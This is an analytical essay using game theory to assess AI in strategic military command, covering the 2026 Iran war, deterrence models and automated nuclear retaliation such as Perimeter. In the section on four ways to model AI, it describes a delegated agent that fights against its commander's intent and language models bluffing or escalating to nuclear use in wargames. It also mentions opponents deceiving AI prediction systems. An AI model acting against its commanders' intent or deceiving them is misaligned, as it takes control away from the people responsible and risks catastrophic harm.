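# Using game theory to assess AI in strategic military command, and what this means for regulation

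## Command-level AI and how to represent it in a game

Command-level AI advises on, makes or carries out decisions about whether to use force, what to threaten, how far to escalate and when to stop. It differs from AI with a narrower task, such as guiding a single drone or picking out tanks in satellite photographs.

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. It suits command-level AI because the effect of a threat depends on whether the opponent believes it. The same threat may win a dispute without a fight or, if the opponent does not believe it, start a war. Armed forces have long used the theory, though mostly below the level of command. *Game Theory in defence applications* (Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the military literature on game theory and found that most of it deals with sensing, tracking and large sensor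 networks.

### Aiming a weapon and deciding on a war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 offers examples of both kinds. In the first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets using the Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir that puts drone video, satellite images and intelligence documents on one map. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen explain the procedure in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it, compares the available aircraft or missiles by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. All of this is weapon-level, because it concerns what to hit and which weapon to use.

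The public assurances also concern AI at the weapon level. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised in March that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). A military can keep that promise and still let software shape the decision to start shooting.

The same war also depended on decisions of another kind: whether to start it, what to demand of Iran, and whether to continue. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Cooper had reportedly told the White House by July that his forces had struck most of the targets on their list. The fighting was still going on in late November. No targeting system could determine what to do after hitting those targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that these systems do not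 address whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success.

Even the gravest known error of the campaign was at the weapon level, because it concerned the choice of a target rather than the decision to go to war. A strike on the first day hit a school in the city of Minab and killed at least 156 people; some counts are above 170. O'Connor cites press reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) cautions that people blame AI even where there is no evidence that anyone used it. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

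A system's name is a poor guide to whether it does command-level or weapon-level work. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September on a command that exists to improve drone operations, which is weapon-level work. Engineers built Maven to find targets, but it now also drafts possible courses of action, and its users include the Joint Staff in Washington. A "course of action" may be the order in which to bomb six radar sites or a proposal to extend the war to a second country. Whether a use of AI is command-level depends on the decision its output informs, not on the product's name or who uses it.

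The distinction also follows a legal division between international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, and the United Nations Charter, which governs whether states may fight at all. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) want scholars to shift their attention "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room", which they call a blind spot in discussions of international regulation. They focus on the decision to begin a war. Command-level AI is slightly broader because it also covers threats made before a war and decisions to escalate or stop once it has begun.

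### Two routes into a decision to use force

Erskine and Miller describe two ways in which existing AI could enter such a decision.

In automated self-defence, a government lets a system respond to an attack on its own, and the response amounts to going to war. Examples are autonomous submarines or aircraft of two states that react to each other until one opens fire, and software that responds to a cyber attack without waiting for orders. In these cases, whoever set the conditions for a response made the decision to go to war months earlier, probably without seeing it that way.

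The US Army's plans for its own computer networks show an early and much milder form of this. Its cyber command is training AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without fresh instructions, for work that includes defending and attacking networks. The commanding general said in October that a human still checks all of this work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He added that his staff decide week by week what the agents may do alone. A separate Army project aims to build agents that detect and respond to intruders autonomously. Expelling an intruder from one's own network is not a use of force, but pursuing the intruder into another state's network might be. An agent that could do so would have moved from the weapon level to the command level without any change in its name or code.

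The other route is decision support, in which a system analyses information or recommends actions to a human who formally decides. Erskine and Miller mention reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested software that predicts an adversary's attacks. In such cases, people still make the final decision about whether to fight.

People tend to accept what a computer tells them, a habit psychologists call automation bias. An officer who approves every recommendation formally makes the decision but has in effect left it to the software. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* cites research by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita on how little protection a "human in the loop" provides when the screen's design pushes users toward agreement. The two routes are therefore less distinct in a headquarters than in theory.

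### Use in 2026, and what governments keep secret

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that US forces used Maven for strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, the system can also search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or future courses of action. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, do part of this work. A former Maven official quoted by CSIS said that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, which is about as close as intelligence work gets to a command-level question. Central Command described a more limited role to Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, saying that the tools screen incoming data so that human analysts can concentrate on verification.

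Planning is moving the same way. In January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, published an AI strategy with seven priority projects. One of them, Agent Network, covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It started in June, and MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes agents that recommend courses of action while humans supervise. Stanley promised human judgment at the centre of "every targeting decision", but this assurance again covers weapons, not planning.

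*The Machine Staff* describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which planning software produced courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97% of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were rated viable. But the vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, the trial lasted two weeks, and "viable" meant that a plan respected limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. A plan can meet that standard and still be a terrible idea, for instance because it frightens the opponent into attacking first.

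Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the use of AI in nuclear command is currently "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. There is less public evidence on China, but *The Machine Staff* refers to procurement documents in which the Chinese military describes decision-support systems partly as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps.

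This account is incomplete. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven produced during the Iran campaign, and Central Command would not name its tools to Manson. Part of the January strategy is in a classified annex. Another of its seven projects, Project Grant, is supposed to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Because deterrence relies on threats, this may be the most clearly command-level project of the seven, but the published text gives it only that one line. None of the officials quoted above has said whether an AI output influenced the decision to start, widen or continue the war. Tong Zhao of Princeton, quoted by Jacobs in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, says that major powers use AI in wargames, but that how far it has entered their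 actual military decisions "remains uncertain".

Analysts must therefore assess these systems by modelling how they would affect a crisis, rather than waiting for a record of how they behaved in one.

### The island

State B holds an island that state A wants. The island is worth 10 to whoever holds it and 0 to the other, and a war lowers each side's payoff by 100. A moves first and can either land troops, which counts as a challenge, or leave the island alone. If A challenges, B can fight or yield.

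| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves the island alone | 0 | 10 |
| A challenges and B yields | 10 | 0 |
| A challenges and B fights | −100 | −100 |

The last line sets each side's payoff from war at −100, regardless of who ends up with the island. Adding the island's value of 10 to the winner's payoff would change none of the results, because it is small next to the loss of 100.

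A and B are the *players*, the parties whose choices determine the outcome. Treating a whole state as one player is a simplification, and AI will later make it harder to justify. A *payoff* is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome. Payoffs also reflect players' attitudes to risk, so each player prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. A *strategy* is a complete plan for the game, so "Fight if A challenges" is a strategy for B even if A never challenges.

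A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, write *x*\* for the set of strategies, *xᵢ*\* for player *i*'s part of it, *x₋ᵢ*\* for everyone else's, and *fᵢ* for player *i*'s payoff. Then *x*\* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative *xᵢ*,

*fᵢ*(*xᵢ*\*, *x₋ᵢ*\*) ≥ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*, *x₋ᵢ*\*).

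The island game has two equilibria in which neither side randomizes. In one, A challenges and B plans to yield. A gets 10 and would get 0 by staying at home, while B gets 0 and would get −100 by fighting. In the other, A stays at home because B plans to fight. A would lose 100 by challenging, and B loses nothing by planning to fight because it never has to do so.

The second equilibrium looks like successful deterrence, but it rests on a threat that B would not carry out. If A lands anyway, B must choose between 0 for yielding and −100 for fighting, so it will yield. Its plan to fight is attractive only if A does not land. *Backward induction* exposes such plans by working out what the player at the last decision in the game would do, then moving back one step at a time. Here, A can foresee that B would yield, so it compares 10 for challenging with 0 for holding back, and challenges. The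 island changes hands without a shot. B's threat to fight is not *credible*, meaning that carrying it out would be against B's interest when the time came.

All this supposes that A knows B's payoffs. Under *incomplete information* at least one player is unsure what another player wants or can do. Perhaps B's leaders would lose office along with the island, and count its loss as −150 where the table has 0. A government of that kind would fight, since −100 is better than −150. Let *q* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B is such a government. A challenge then brings A an average of

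10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 10 − 110*q*,

which is positive only if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9%. B does not have to be fierce in order to keep its island. It has to leave A with a suspicion of one in eleven that it is. This gives B a reason to look fierce and gives A a reason to invest in anything that promises to tell a bluff from a real threat.

### Chicken

The best-known model of a crisis is the game of Chicken. Two drivers race toward each other, and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both die. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to this game. To apply it to the island and its payoffs, suppose that nobody holds the island yet and both fleets are on their way. If both turn back, each keeps an even chance of getting the island later, and that chance is worth 5.

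| | B turns back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A turns back** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **A presses on** | 10, 0 | −100, −100 |

A's payoff comes first in each pair. The two sides choose simultaneously, so we can't solve the game by reasoning back from a last move. In two equilibria, one fleet presses on and the other turns back. In a third, the sides use mixed strategies, meaning that each chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Each presses on with probability 1/21, which gives the other side the same average payoff whether it presses on or turns back. Both press on, and collide, about once in 441 crises. War is rare in this equilibrium, but it happens even though both players are perfectly rational and want to avoid it.

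The classic tactic in Chicken is to throw the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching. The other driver's only sensible choice is then to swerve. In the first version of the island game, A gets this advantage automatically, because its troops land before B decides and A cannot withdraw them afterwards. To gain the advantage instead, B would have to commit itself irreversibly before A sails.

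### Four ways to put the AI into the game

Before calculating anything, the modeller has to decide where a machine fits in the game, and this choice strongly affects the result. There are four main options.

The AI can be a **commitment device**, an arrangement that removes a player's later freedom to back down. Suppose B installs a system that automatically attacks any landing force. B no longer chooses between fighting and yielding. A now gets −100 from landing and 0 from staying at home, so it stays at home, and B keeps its 10 without the device firing. This representation shows how a player can gain by losing an option. It naturally suits automated retaliation, where a system launches a response without a fresh human decision. (The usual historical example is Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to pass on nuclear launch orders if the leadership was dead.) But the model leaves out machine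 error. Its device never mistakes a fishing fleet for a landing and never fails to fire when it should, whereas real systems can make either error. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) observes that autonomous weapons can make threats more credible without a large mobilisation, but also create new openings for unintended escalation.

Treating the AI as a **noisy source of information** fits most of what officials have described in Iran. The human still decides, but the machine changes what the human believes. In an invented example, A thinks there is a 20% chance that B would fight. That is above the one-in-eleven threshold, so without advice A stays at home and there is no war. A then acquires a system that predicts B's response and is right nine times out of ten, whichever kind of government B has. It will predict that B yields in 74% of cases, made up of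 72% in which B would yield and 2% in which it would fight. The chance of a fight after that prediction is 0.02/0.74, less than 3%, so A lands. On average A gains 5.2 from owning the system (0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 100).

Buying the system serves A's own interests very well, but it raises the probability of war from zero to 2% and the average combined loss from war for both sides from zero to 4. The crisis becomes more dangerous even though the system is accurate and A uses it correctly. An assessment of only the predictions' accuracy, or only A's interests, would miss this.

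The calculation also optimistically assumes that the commander weighs the prediction exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose the system is right only six times in ten. After it predicts "B yields", there is still a one in seven chance that B will fight, so a careful commander does not land the troops. A commander who treats the prediction as certain lands them and loses 5.7 on average. Models of this kind leave out such deference unless the modeller explicitly adds it.

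A third possibility is an **agent acting for a commander**, meaning software to which B has delegated the final choice. If the agent's payoffs are the same as B's, the outcome does not change, because 0 is still better than −100 and the agent yields. Delegation matters when the agent's goals, information or speed differ from the commander's. Suppose its developers trained it in exercises that punished the loss of territory, and it now values losing the island at −150. It will fight, because −100 is better than −150. If A does not know this, A lands, and B enters a war that its government would have refused. This is a command failure, in which forces act in a way that the responsible commander did not intend or would not have allowed. In its strategy, the Department of War explicitly accepts some risk of this kind, stating that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect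 alignment", where alignment means the fit between what a system does and what its users want. A weakness of this representation is that it requires the software to have stable payoffs that somebody could in principle write down, and a language model whose advice shifts with the wording of a question may not have them.

Finally, the AI can be a **player with objectives of its own**. Of the four representations, only this one lets researchers study deception by the machine itself. In 1980 analysts at the RAND Corporation began to build a computerised wargame in which rule-based programs could play the United States and the Soviet Union, and humans could step in. Language models now fill such roles. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had them play nuclear crises. He had each model declare an intention separately from choosing an action, so that he could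 see whether it bluffed.

Representing the AI as a player invites the largest mistakes, because somebody has to supply its objectives. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In two versions the players found ways out of the dispute. In a third, one side was instructed to resolve it on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. Each version was run only a few times and the article draws no firm conclusion, but a modeller should at least suspect that the instruction caused the escalation. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) adds that such games produce data about language models, not about the people who decide on wars. Representing the AI as a player also removes those people from the game, although Jacobs reports that Payne and Zhao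 agree no state is likely to give an autonomous system direct control of nuclear weapons soon.

Whether to model a real system as a source of information or as an agent depends mostly on who can still reject its output and how much time they have to do so. Maven is a source of information when the officer using it questions its output, but an agent when the officer has thirty seconds and approves everything. A sensible analysis would model the crisis both ways and check whether the result changes.

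### What the opponent can see

Each of these models also needs an assumption about what the other side knows. B's automatic defence keeps the peace if A knows about it before sailing. If B installs it in secret, A lands as before and both sides lose 100. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but plans to announce it a few days later, too late to deter an attack. Similarly, the over-protective agent deters A only if A knows about it, and otherwise it starts a war.

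Publicity has nearly the opposite effect on AI used as a source of information. Once B learns that A relies on software to predict its behaviour, B can act to mislead the software. *The Machine Staff* warns of decoy formations and false signals aimed at a headquarters that has cut too many of its human analysts. In the island game, a B that would yield now has good reason to imitate one that would fight. The system's nine-in-ten accuracy dates from when nobody was trying to fool it, so A should no longer count on it.

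A government that promises its public that a human will always decide also tells its opponent that it can still yield. If A believes such a promise from B, they are back in the original game, where B loses the island. B would therefore like its citizens to believe that a human decides and A to believe that the machine does. B cannot easily convince both, so an analyst should be slow to treat what it tells either audience as evidence of how the system works.

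A also cannot observe the rule by which B's program chooses between fighting and yielding, as it could photograph a fleet, and the program may soon change. The January strategy requires the newest commercial models to reach US forces within 30 days of their public release. If B worked to the same timetable, even a complete and accurate description of its system, obtained by A's spies, could be out of date within weeks, and A would have no way of knowing whether the new version would still yield.

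## Automated threats: when they deter and what they cost

In the island game, a machine that attacks any landing force lets B keep its island without fighting. This result holds only if the machine never errs and A knows it exists. If the machine can err, B risks an accidental war to keep the island. If A cannot check that the machine exists, B may do better by pretending to have one.

### Schelling's argument for giving up control

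The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of automated threats in the 1960s, with nuclear weapons in mind. A government that threatens nuclear war over a small territory also threatens to ruin itself, so its opponent can expect it to reconsider when the time comes. Schelling's answer was to remove the chance to reconsider, using a "little black box" that responds to the opponent's actions by itself. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) discusses this device and quotes the reasoning behind it: the "more automatic it is, the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions".

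Governments have weaker ways to bind themselves to a threat. They can make it in public, so that backing down damages their reputation, keep missiles on high alert, or let officers in the field decide on a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that a person must still choose to fire in each case. A computer has no scruples about firing unless somebody programs them in. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that a computer is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

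An override, meaning a human's ability to stop the device in the time available, would let B cancel an attack on a fishing fleet that the device mistook for a landing. But it would also let B choose once again to yield to a real landing. B therefore cannot have both a dependable override and the full deterrent effect unless it hides the override from A.

The discussion so far concerns a state that can carry out its threat but would rather not. A state may also be willing to retaliate but unable to, because the first missiles killed everyone with the authority to give the order. The best-known automated system in nuclear history dealt with this second problem.

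### What Perimeter left to people

Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, was a set of command missiles that would fly over the Soviet Union after an attack and transmit launch orders directly to the surviving missile silos. According to findings by the American researcher Bruce Blair, reported in The Independent, US intelligence watched a test on 13 November 1984 in which a communications rocket and a remotely fired SS-18 missile were launched 40 minutes apart. Colonel Valery Yarynich's job was to perfect the system, which West Hawaii Today (2012) calls "partially automatic". It entered combat duty in 1985.

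Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the procedure around it. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the political and military leaders would confer over a secure line and could send a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not itself order a launch. Normally the leaders would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate. They could decide not to, for instance if a single missile had arrived and looked like an accident.

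The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to act if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system would shut down if the line to the General Staff still worked and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack. If the line was dead, launch authority went to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That person, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer, still had to press the button.

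Witnesses disagree about whether Perimeter could also work without that person. In Blair's account, sensors set off the command rockets automatically. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted with Soviet officials. One of them, General Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger, judged it too dangerous and unreliable, and abandoned it. Several others said the trigger was deployed, but was to be activated only in a crisis.

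Podvig's evidence supports Danilevich. He cites Soviet documents suggesting that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode during a period of tension and notifying the adversary. This proposal closely matched Schelling's black box, including the announcement. The leadership did not give the idea enough support, and the system never operated in that mode. Podvig also warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and that no outsider knows how much autonomy the reserve post had. On the best available reading, people had to switch the system on, the machinery would then detect an attack and transfer authority, and people would decide whether to launch. If so, Perimeter falls short of automated retaliation, which needs no fresh human decision.

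Perimeter's makers presented it less as a threat than as a restraint on their own side. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, gave this explanation. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. Both sources had reason to present the system favorably, but their explanation fits the secrecy around it. According to Podvig, Moscow made no attempt to explain the basic principles of its command procedures to Washington. If the system had been meant to frighten Americans, Moscow would have had reason to tell them about it. As late as 2009, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described the *Wired* article as a public unveiling of the system.

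The system may still be in service. Russian Defense Policy, a blog, translates an interview in which General Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, said that it was working and had been improved. Asked whether it guaranteed retaliation, he cautioned that by the time it operated, Russia would have only the missiles that had survived the first strike.

### The case for an American dead hand

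*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) starts from the shrinking time a president has to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15. A RAND engineer quoted in the paper estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile would take perhaps six minutes. Other new missiles fly low or change course, so the United States may also detect them later. Lowther and McGiffin call this "attack-time compression". If an enemy believes it can strike before the president can respond, deterrence fails regardless of how many warheads the United States has.

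Lowther and McGiffin consider three remedies that leave the decision to humans, and see serious drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on roads and railways, and accept that many Americans would die before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, a policy they call antithetical to American values. Or it could place fast missiles near its adversaries' borders, so that those countries faced the same danger and had a reason to negotiate.

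Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option is a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The software would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. It would have far more discretion than Perimeter had, because it would assess the incoming attack itself. They concede that AI is "no panacea", that its failures are numerous, and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by practice, the way a program can learn the board game Go. They claim only that the United States must do something about shrinking decision time, and say that the choice of remedy is not their main concern. They returned to the subject in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks.

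Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes the premise in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He observes that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long flight, so the president would have more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of the command that directs US nuclear forces. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could surprise Washington, but they could in the Cold War too, and the United States dealt with this by dispersing its leaders.

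Even if the threat had grown, O'Brien doubts that a machine could handle the information. In Go, both players can see every stone, but in a crisis an adversary feeds false data to the other side's sensors, and once fighting starts it destroys some of them. Software that reacts to every gap in the data will launch by mistake. If its designers make it ignore the gaps, it's hard to see how it would be faster or more reliable than the officers it replaces. O'Brien accepts AI as an aid to intelligence analysts, who can miss connections. In 1962, the CIA had photographs of the same Soviet ship at a warhead storage base and in a Cuban port, but did not connect them until the missile crisis was over. For guaranteed retaliation, he prefers submarines carrying sealed orders, mobile command posts, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

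Johnson also objects that the ethics of war requires a proper authority to decide on the use of force, and that a program cannot be one. He notes that an enemy could provoke a launch by spoofing the sensors, or prevent one with a cyber attack.

O'Brien's argument about warning time is more convincing, at least for the weapons he discusses. His cheaper remedies also address Lowther and McGiffin's concern about whether the United States would be able to retaliate, but they would not help a government whose enemies doubt that it wants to. Such a government still has a reason to automate retaliation, though whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the device would go off by mistake.

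### The price of a false alarm

B installs a device that attacks any landing force, and A knows this. The device also has a false-alarm rate *e*, the probability in each crisis that it attacks even though A has not landed. Sensors and software can produce such errors in many ways, but only the total rate matters here.

Without the device, A lands, B yields and B gets 0. With it, A stays at home. B then keeps its 10 unless there is a false alarm, which means war and −100. B's average payoff is

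10(1 − *e*) − 100*e* = 10 − 110*e*.

This is better than 0 if *e* is below 10/110, or about 9.1%, so B gains from any device that starts an unwanted war in a smaller share of crises than that. By its own payoffs, a purely self-interested government could be right to install a machine with a one-in-twelve chance of starting a catastrophic war in a crisis.

The joint risk of the crisis is the expected harm to both sides. War would bring them a combined loss of 200, so a device with false-alarm rate *e* adds an expected loss of 200*e*. In the simple game, the crisis is safe without the device because B always yields, so any false-alarm rate above zero makes it more dangerous.

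That comparison is a little unfair to the device, since landings are rarely safe. Suppose that a challenge leads to war with probability *w* even though B wants to yield, perhaps because a frightened garrison opens fire before its orders arrive. The expected joint loss without the device is then 200*w*, and the device lowers the joint risk only if *e* is below *w*. B's own calculation changes too. It now expects −100*w* without the device, so it gains from installing it if

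10 − 110*e* > −100*w*, that is, if *e* < (10 + 100*w*)/110.

With *w* at 2%, B's limit is 12/110, or 10.9%. The danger in the original crisis makes B more tolerant of errors than before, but the joint limit is only 2%. In the following table, A lands when there is no device and stays home when there is one.

| Situation (*w* = 2%) | Chance of war | B's average payoff | A's average payoff | Expected joint loss from war |
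|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 2% | −2 | 7.8 | 4 |
| Device, *e* = 1% | 1% | 8.9 | −1 | 2 |
| Device, *e* = 2% | 2% | 7.8 | −2 | 4 |
| Device, *e* = 5% | 5% | 4.5 | −5 | 10 |
| Device, *e* = 10.9% | 10.9% | −2 | −10.9 | 21.8 |

A device with a 1% false-alarm rate saves the island and makes the crisis safer, which is the strongest case for automation. At 5%, B is still much better off with the device than without it, but war is two and a half times as likely. In the last row, B is no better off with the device than without it, and the joint loss is more than five times as large.

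The two limits differ because B counts 10 for keeping the island, while in the joint account A's loss of the same 10 offsets that gain. B also ignores the harm that war does to A, but this doesn't contribute to the gap, because B ignores it both when the device starts a war and when a landing does. If the island were worth nothing, B's limit would also be *w*. If it were worth 50, B would accept a false-alarm rate of up to one in three even with *w* at zero.

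B's tolerance falls as the losses from war grow. If each side loses 10,000 in a war, which may be closer to the losses in a nuclear exchange over an island, B's limit with *w* at zero falls sharply, to about 0.1%, but the joint limit is still zero.

The calculation also shows that such a device would appeal to governments whose threats are not believed. If A already thinks that B would fight with a probability above 1/11, A is deterred without the device, and installing it only adds the risk of false alarms.

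### How little belief is enough

Now suppose A doesn't know whether the device exists, and assigns probability *p* that it does. Suppose also that the device detects a real landing 90% of the time and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that B yields whenever no device intervenes.

If the device exists, landing brings A an average of −89 (a 90% chance of −100 and a 10% chance of 10). If it does not exist, landing brings 10. Staying at home brings −1 if the device exists, because it may go off anyway, and 0 otherwise. A is therefore deterred if

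−89*p* + 10(1 − *p*) < −*p*, which gives *p* > 10/98, or about 10.2%.

A can think there is a nearly 90% chance that B is lying about the device and still be wise not to attempt a landing. Even if the device missed half of all landings, A would be deterred if it thought there was at least about an 18.5% chance that the device was real.

As long as A cannot observe the device, B should never build it, because B does better by bluffing whether or not A lands. If A stays at home, B gets 8.9 on average with a real device and the full 10 with a bluff, since there is no device to malfunction. If A lands, B gets an average of −90 with a real device, but if B was bluffing, it yields and gets 0.

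A can make the same calculation, which undermines the bluff. If every government would rather claim to have a device than build one, A should give the claim alone no weight. A needs some other reason to put the probability above 10%. It might have spies' reports, have watched a test, or know that B wanted automation for its own purposes. A government that feared a decapitating strike, as Moscow did, might build a system that an island alone would not justify. Its later threats about an island would then be much easier to believe.

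Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, give several such reasons. A leader who is losing a war may seem desperate enough to automate. An autocrat who distrusts his generals may prefer a machine to them. Public statements put a leader's reputation at stake, and a state caught bluffing once will find it harder to convince others the next time. Direct proof is harder to provide. The program's source code would be the most convincing evidence, but no state is likely to show it to an enemy who could search it for weaknesses. A photograph of the control room wouldn't show whether the system was switched on or had a hidden override.

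The difficulty of proof also hurts A. Before it can safely land, A has to be about 90% sure that there is no device, and intelligence agencies are seldom that sure that a piece of software doesn't exist. A chance of about one in ten that the device exists is enough to deter A, so a test and a history of building such devices may be sufficient evidence, even without perfect proof.

### Asking British politicians

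No state has tried to win a crisis by announcing an automated launch system, so these results can't be checked against history. Schwartz and Horowitz instead presented the threat to people in surveys. Their scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, people keep control of the launch, while in the other, artificial intelligence would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack. The device's owner here is an invader who wants to keep what he has taken. The island calculation allows for this, because it doesn't require the owner to be the rightful holder.

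Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times:

| Sample | Date | Design | Effect of automation on belief that Russia would launch | Effect on willingness to cross Putin's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public | September 2023 | Each person saw one version | Up 12.3 percentage points | Significantly lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | Same, with milder wording | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly |
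| 117 Members of Parliament | October 2024 | Each MP saw both versions, in random order | None: about 39% in both | Down about 9 points |

The first version told respondents outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence from later versions because a real system might well have an override. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz put the effect on the public's belief at over 13 points and mention a sample of more than 1,000, so the figure may come from the second survey. They call the whole range, 9 to 13 points, "meaningful but modest".

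In the first survey, 20% of respondents who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human one. But between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, perhaps because they thought the threat was a bluff.

The result for the MPs is the hardest to fit to the theory. They became less willing to defend Estonia, as Schelling would have predicted, but on average they did not find the automated threat any more believable. In the island game, a device deters only by raising A's estimate that a landing will lead to war, so something else seems to have made the MPs less willing.

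Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their 39% estimate when a computer was involved, and wanted to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that backing down from an unprecedented machine would be easier to explain to voters than backing down from Putin. Johnson had earlier made a similar theoretical argument that when the danger comes from something outside the leaders' control, the crisis is less a test of wills and leaders lose less prestige by backing down. If so, automation in the game would raise A's payoff from staying at home without changing its beliefs. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The nine-point difference itself also needs confirmation, because there were only 117 MPs, and each saw both versions and could guess what the comparison was about.

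The island game gives B's unaided threat no credibility, but the 39% figure for the human threat shows that these politicians took Putin's unaided threat quite seriously. With the island's payoffs, a 39% chance of a fight would be several times what is needed to deter A, so B would have no use for a device. Automation is likely to benefit a state less if it has already frightened people by other means.

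In the first survey, automation also raised the public's estimate of the risk of a mistaken Russian launch by more than 13 points, though it made no significant difference to the MPs' estimate. An aggressor might welcome such fears, because they give its opponent another reason to end the crisis quickly. An earlier version of the research, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also compares the automated threat with a vague one that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. The automated threat made the public more hostile to Russia and more favourable to military spending than the vague threat did, but not significantly more than an explicit human threat did. This suggests that the resentment came more from the open nuclear threat than from the automation.

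In every version, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on. The experiments therefore tested a threat that came with proof. A real government that only announced a device should expect a smaller effect.

### When both sides commit blind

So far only one side has had a device. Now suppose that nobody holds the island yet and that each government can install a device before its fleet sails, without seeing whether the other has done so. This is the game of Chicken again, with installing a device replacing pressing on. The payoffs are the same. Each side gets 5 if neither installs a device and −100 if both do. If only one does, it gets 10 and the other gets 0.

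Let *c* be the probability that the other side installs a machine. The expected payoff is 10(1 − *c*) − 100*c* from installing one and 5(1 − *c*) from holding back. These are equal when 5(1 − *c*) = 100*c*, so *c* = 1/21. This is the same equilibrium rate as in the original game, and it again leads to war in 1/441 of crises, or about 0.23%, even if the machines never malfunction.

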